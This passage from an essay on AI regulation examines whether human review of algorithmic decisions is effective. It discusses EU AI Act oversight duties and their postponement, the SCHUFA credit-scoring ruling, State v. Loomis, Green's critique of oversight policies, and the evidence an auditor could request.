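Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the July amendment left these words unchanged. If competence means being able to catch the tool's errors, a hospital has to test the doctor for it, but if it means qualifications and experience with the tool, she will look more competent with each year of use.

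The May 2026 version of Article 26 also required deployers to monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, but at least six months. A court that deleted its logs after six months could not compare its decisions with rearrests over two years. Automatic logs may also omit the reviewer's reasons and what she thought before seeing the advice.

### Later deadlines and unfinished guidance

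These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment, credit and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A job centre that introduced a tool in 2026 and didn't change its design could therefore have until 2030, while a bank that did the same might never have to comply. The amendment also weakened a general training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but now they have to take measures to support its development.

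The lawmakers attributed the delay partly to late technical standards. DIN, Germany's standards body, published a draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may be less helpful to a hospital that only uses a tool.

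The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk, and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. The amended Act requires those later guidelines to cover Articles 14 and 26, and they could settle whether a reviewer's competence must include a demonstrated ability to catch errors.

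### Data protection and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. One exception is when the person has explicitly consented, but they can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

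Verfassungsblog (2023) breaks the rule into three conditions: the decision must be about an individual, be made solely by automated processing, and have effects of this kind. The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA maintained that its business partners made the decisions, but a low score had led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's reasoning that there would be a gap in legal protection if only the lender's refusal counted as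 a decision.

A high refusal rate doesn't show how strongly a bank draws on a score. Suppose that three banks each assess 100 applicants with low scores, and that staff record a decision before they see the score:

| Bank | Refusals before seeing the score | Final refusals |
|---|---|---|
| A: new staff with good evidence of their own | 93 | 95 |
| B: new staff who defer to the score | 60 | 95 |
| C: staff who have used the score for years | 93 | 95 |

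Bank B clearly draws strongly on the score. Bank C looks just like Bank A, but its staff may have learned from earlier scores whom to refuse, and might have refused only 60 when they were new. The ruling did not address this kind of learning. To tell A from C, an auditor would have to give the same files to people who have never used the score.

If Bank C stopped buying scores, its staff could keep refusing the same applicants, and Article 22 would not apply because there would be no automated processing. Palmiotto (2024) makes a similar but broader complaint in *When is a decision automated* about migration and asylum, where legal definitions fit poorly because many systems assist officials without replacing them.

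In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) recommends examining a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. Independence would be the most useful of these criteria here if regulators took it to include independence from beliefs the reviewer has learned from the tool.

### *State v. Loomis*

In the leading American case, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied, according to the opinion on FindLaw. His pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high-risk on all three of its charts, along with a warning not to use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge still cited the assessment as one reason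 for refusing probation.

Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of his COMPAS score because its formula was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in July 2016. It held that judges may consider COMPAS scores within certain limits, and that Loomis's score had not determined his sentence because other independent factors supported it, according to *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* by equivant, the tool's vendor. Judges may not use a score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

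The court also required warnings with the scores, as ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported. They tell the judge that:

- the company keeps secret how it weighs the factors;
- the scores rest on group data and cannot identify which individuals will reoffend;
- some studies suggest that the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population;
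- its makers designed it for decisions by corrections departments, such as those about treatment and supervision.

None of these warnings concerns causes. A judge could accept all of them and still believe that changing a man's attitudes would stop him from offending. After seeing a high score, she could also easily supply "independent" factors, such as the defendant's long record and lack of a job. COMPAS uses criminal history and has a scale for work, so she may be counting the same facts twice, as the radiologists did with the shadow on the X-ray. She may also have come to believe from years of COMPAS reports that unemployment leads to crime. Under *Loomis*, a reason can be independent of the score even if the judge's belief in it came from the tool.

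In her concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson wrote that a judge who considers such a tool must put "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record. That would give an auditor more to examine, although a judge who shares the theory behind the tool could give lengthy reasons based on it. The decision binds only Wisconsin's courts.

### Green's objection and the replies

Green challenges the idea behind all these rules in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2022. He sorts oversight policies into those that restrict solely automated decisions, those that preserve human discretion, and those that require "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three types require oversight that people can't reliably provide, make faulty tools look acceptable, and shift blame from the officials and companies who chose a tool to the employee who failed to correct it.

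Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the tool.

Some defenders of human review value it for reasons other than catching errors. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a law firm's article published by In Principle, traces mandatory oversight to respect for human autonomy and defends giving people primacy, though it acknowledges doubts about whether they can oversee a machine that surpasses them. On this view, a person should make important decisions about other people even if her decisions are no better than the machine's. Another argument is that a named reviewer can explain a decision and answer for it. Both arguments are somewhat weaker if the reviewer's reasons come from the tool, because she is then exercising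 less of her own judgement than it appears.

Others want to test oversight and improve it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous, rigorous assessment of whether human control works, because oversight may even make matters worse without such assessment. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, calls oversight an important safeguard but no "silver bullet". It adds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until its developers have fixed it. This is close to Green's position, which differs mainly in requiring evidence about the reviewers before an agency adopts the tool.

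The Allegheny call workers often noticed wrong scores, which shows that human review can catch errors under good conditions. This is a reason not to treat Green's conclusion as a fixed fact about people, but it does not justify a law that requires a reviewer without requiring those conditions.

Courts are a hard case because judges have unusual authority but may lack the other things Article 26 requires. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, considers what happens if judges must oversee the decision support systems they use. She weighs their professional duties, skills, motivations and biases, concludes that the task is too big for them alone, and proposes another way to involve judges in oversight. A judge who sees one case at a time could hardly discover that a tool is wrong about a whole class of defendants. *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*,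 a related AlgoSoc research project, adds that experiments to improve review are difficult in courts because people's liberty is at stake.

Public reaction is unlikely to expose weak human review. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants in total evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. People generally regard decisions by machines as less fair than decisions by judges. Adding a human reviewer removed this gap, even when the reviewer's scrutiny was minimal. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

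Chen and colleagues use "human-washing" to name the danger that nominal review may make a badly flawed process seem legitimate. Their result supports part of Green's argument, since it suggests that an agency could gain public acceptance without careful review. It does not show that agencies do this, and people whose own liberty is at stake may hold different opinions from people judging described cases.

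### What an auditor could ask for

Organisations often point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person can find an error. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests, such as checklists, can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. An auditor can still ask for better evidence on each legal requirement:

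| Legal wording | Weak proof | Better proof |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14: "correctly interpret" the output | A manual and a chart of feature attributions | Reviewers' answers, given without the tool, about what would happen under a different action |
| Article 14: "remain aware" of automation bias | A list of who attended training | Catch rates for planted clerical errors and for errors the tool's theory would hide |
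| Article 14: "disregard, override or reverse" | An override button | The time and approvals an override takes, and the share of overrides that were right |
| Article 26: "competence, training and authority" | An organisation chart and CVs | Unaided decisions, compared with those of people who have never used the tool |
| Article 26: "necessary support" | A workload policy | The minutes reviewers actually have for each case |
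| GDPR and SCHUFA: "solely" and "draws strongly" | A signature on each decision | Judgements recorded before the advice appeared, and how often they changed afterwards |
| *Loomis*: other independent factors | A list of factors in the transcript | A check on which of them the tool already counts, and the judge's reasons in cases without a score |

These are suggestions for gathering evidence, and no court or regulator has made the whole list a legal test. The EDPS checklist supports several of them, including testing staff without the tool, planting anomalies, measuring how many errors staff detect and recording every override. The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves and states that it is not a formal compliance tool, but an auditor elsewhere could use it to decide which records to request.

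The checklist has no item on causal beliefs. It also does not call for a comparison group of staff who work without the tool, although the tissue experiments showed that an auditor could badly underestimate the tool's effect without one.

The EDPS gives sampling 10% of decision logs as an example. For an office with 5,000 cases, that would be 500 files. If the tool's advice is wrong in a tenth of them, the auditor can use those 50 errors to estimate the share that reviewers catch, with a margin of about 14 percentage points either way. Someone first has to identify the errors, preferably experts who have never used the tool, because an auditor who relies on its explanations could miss the same errors as the reviewers.
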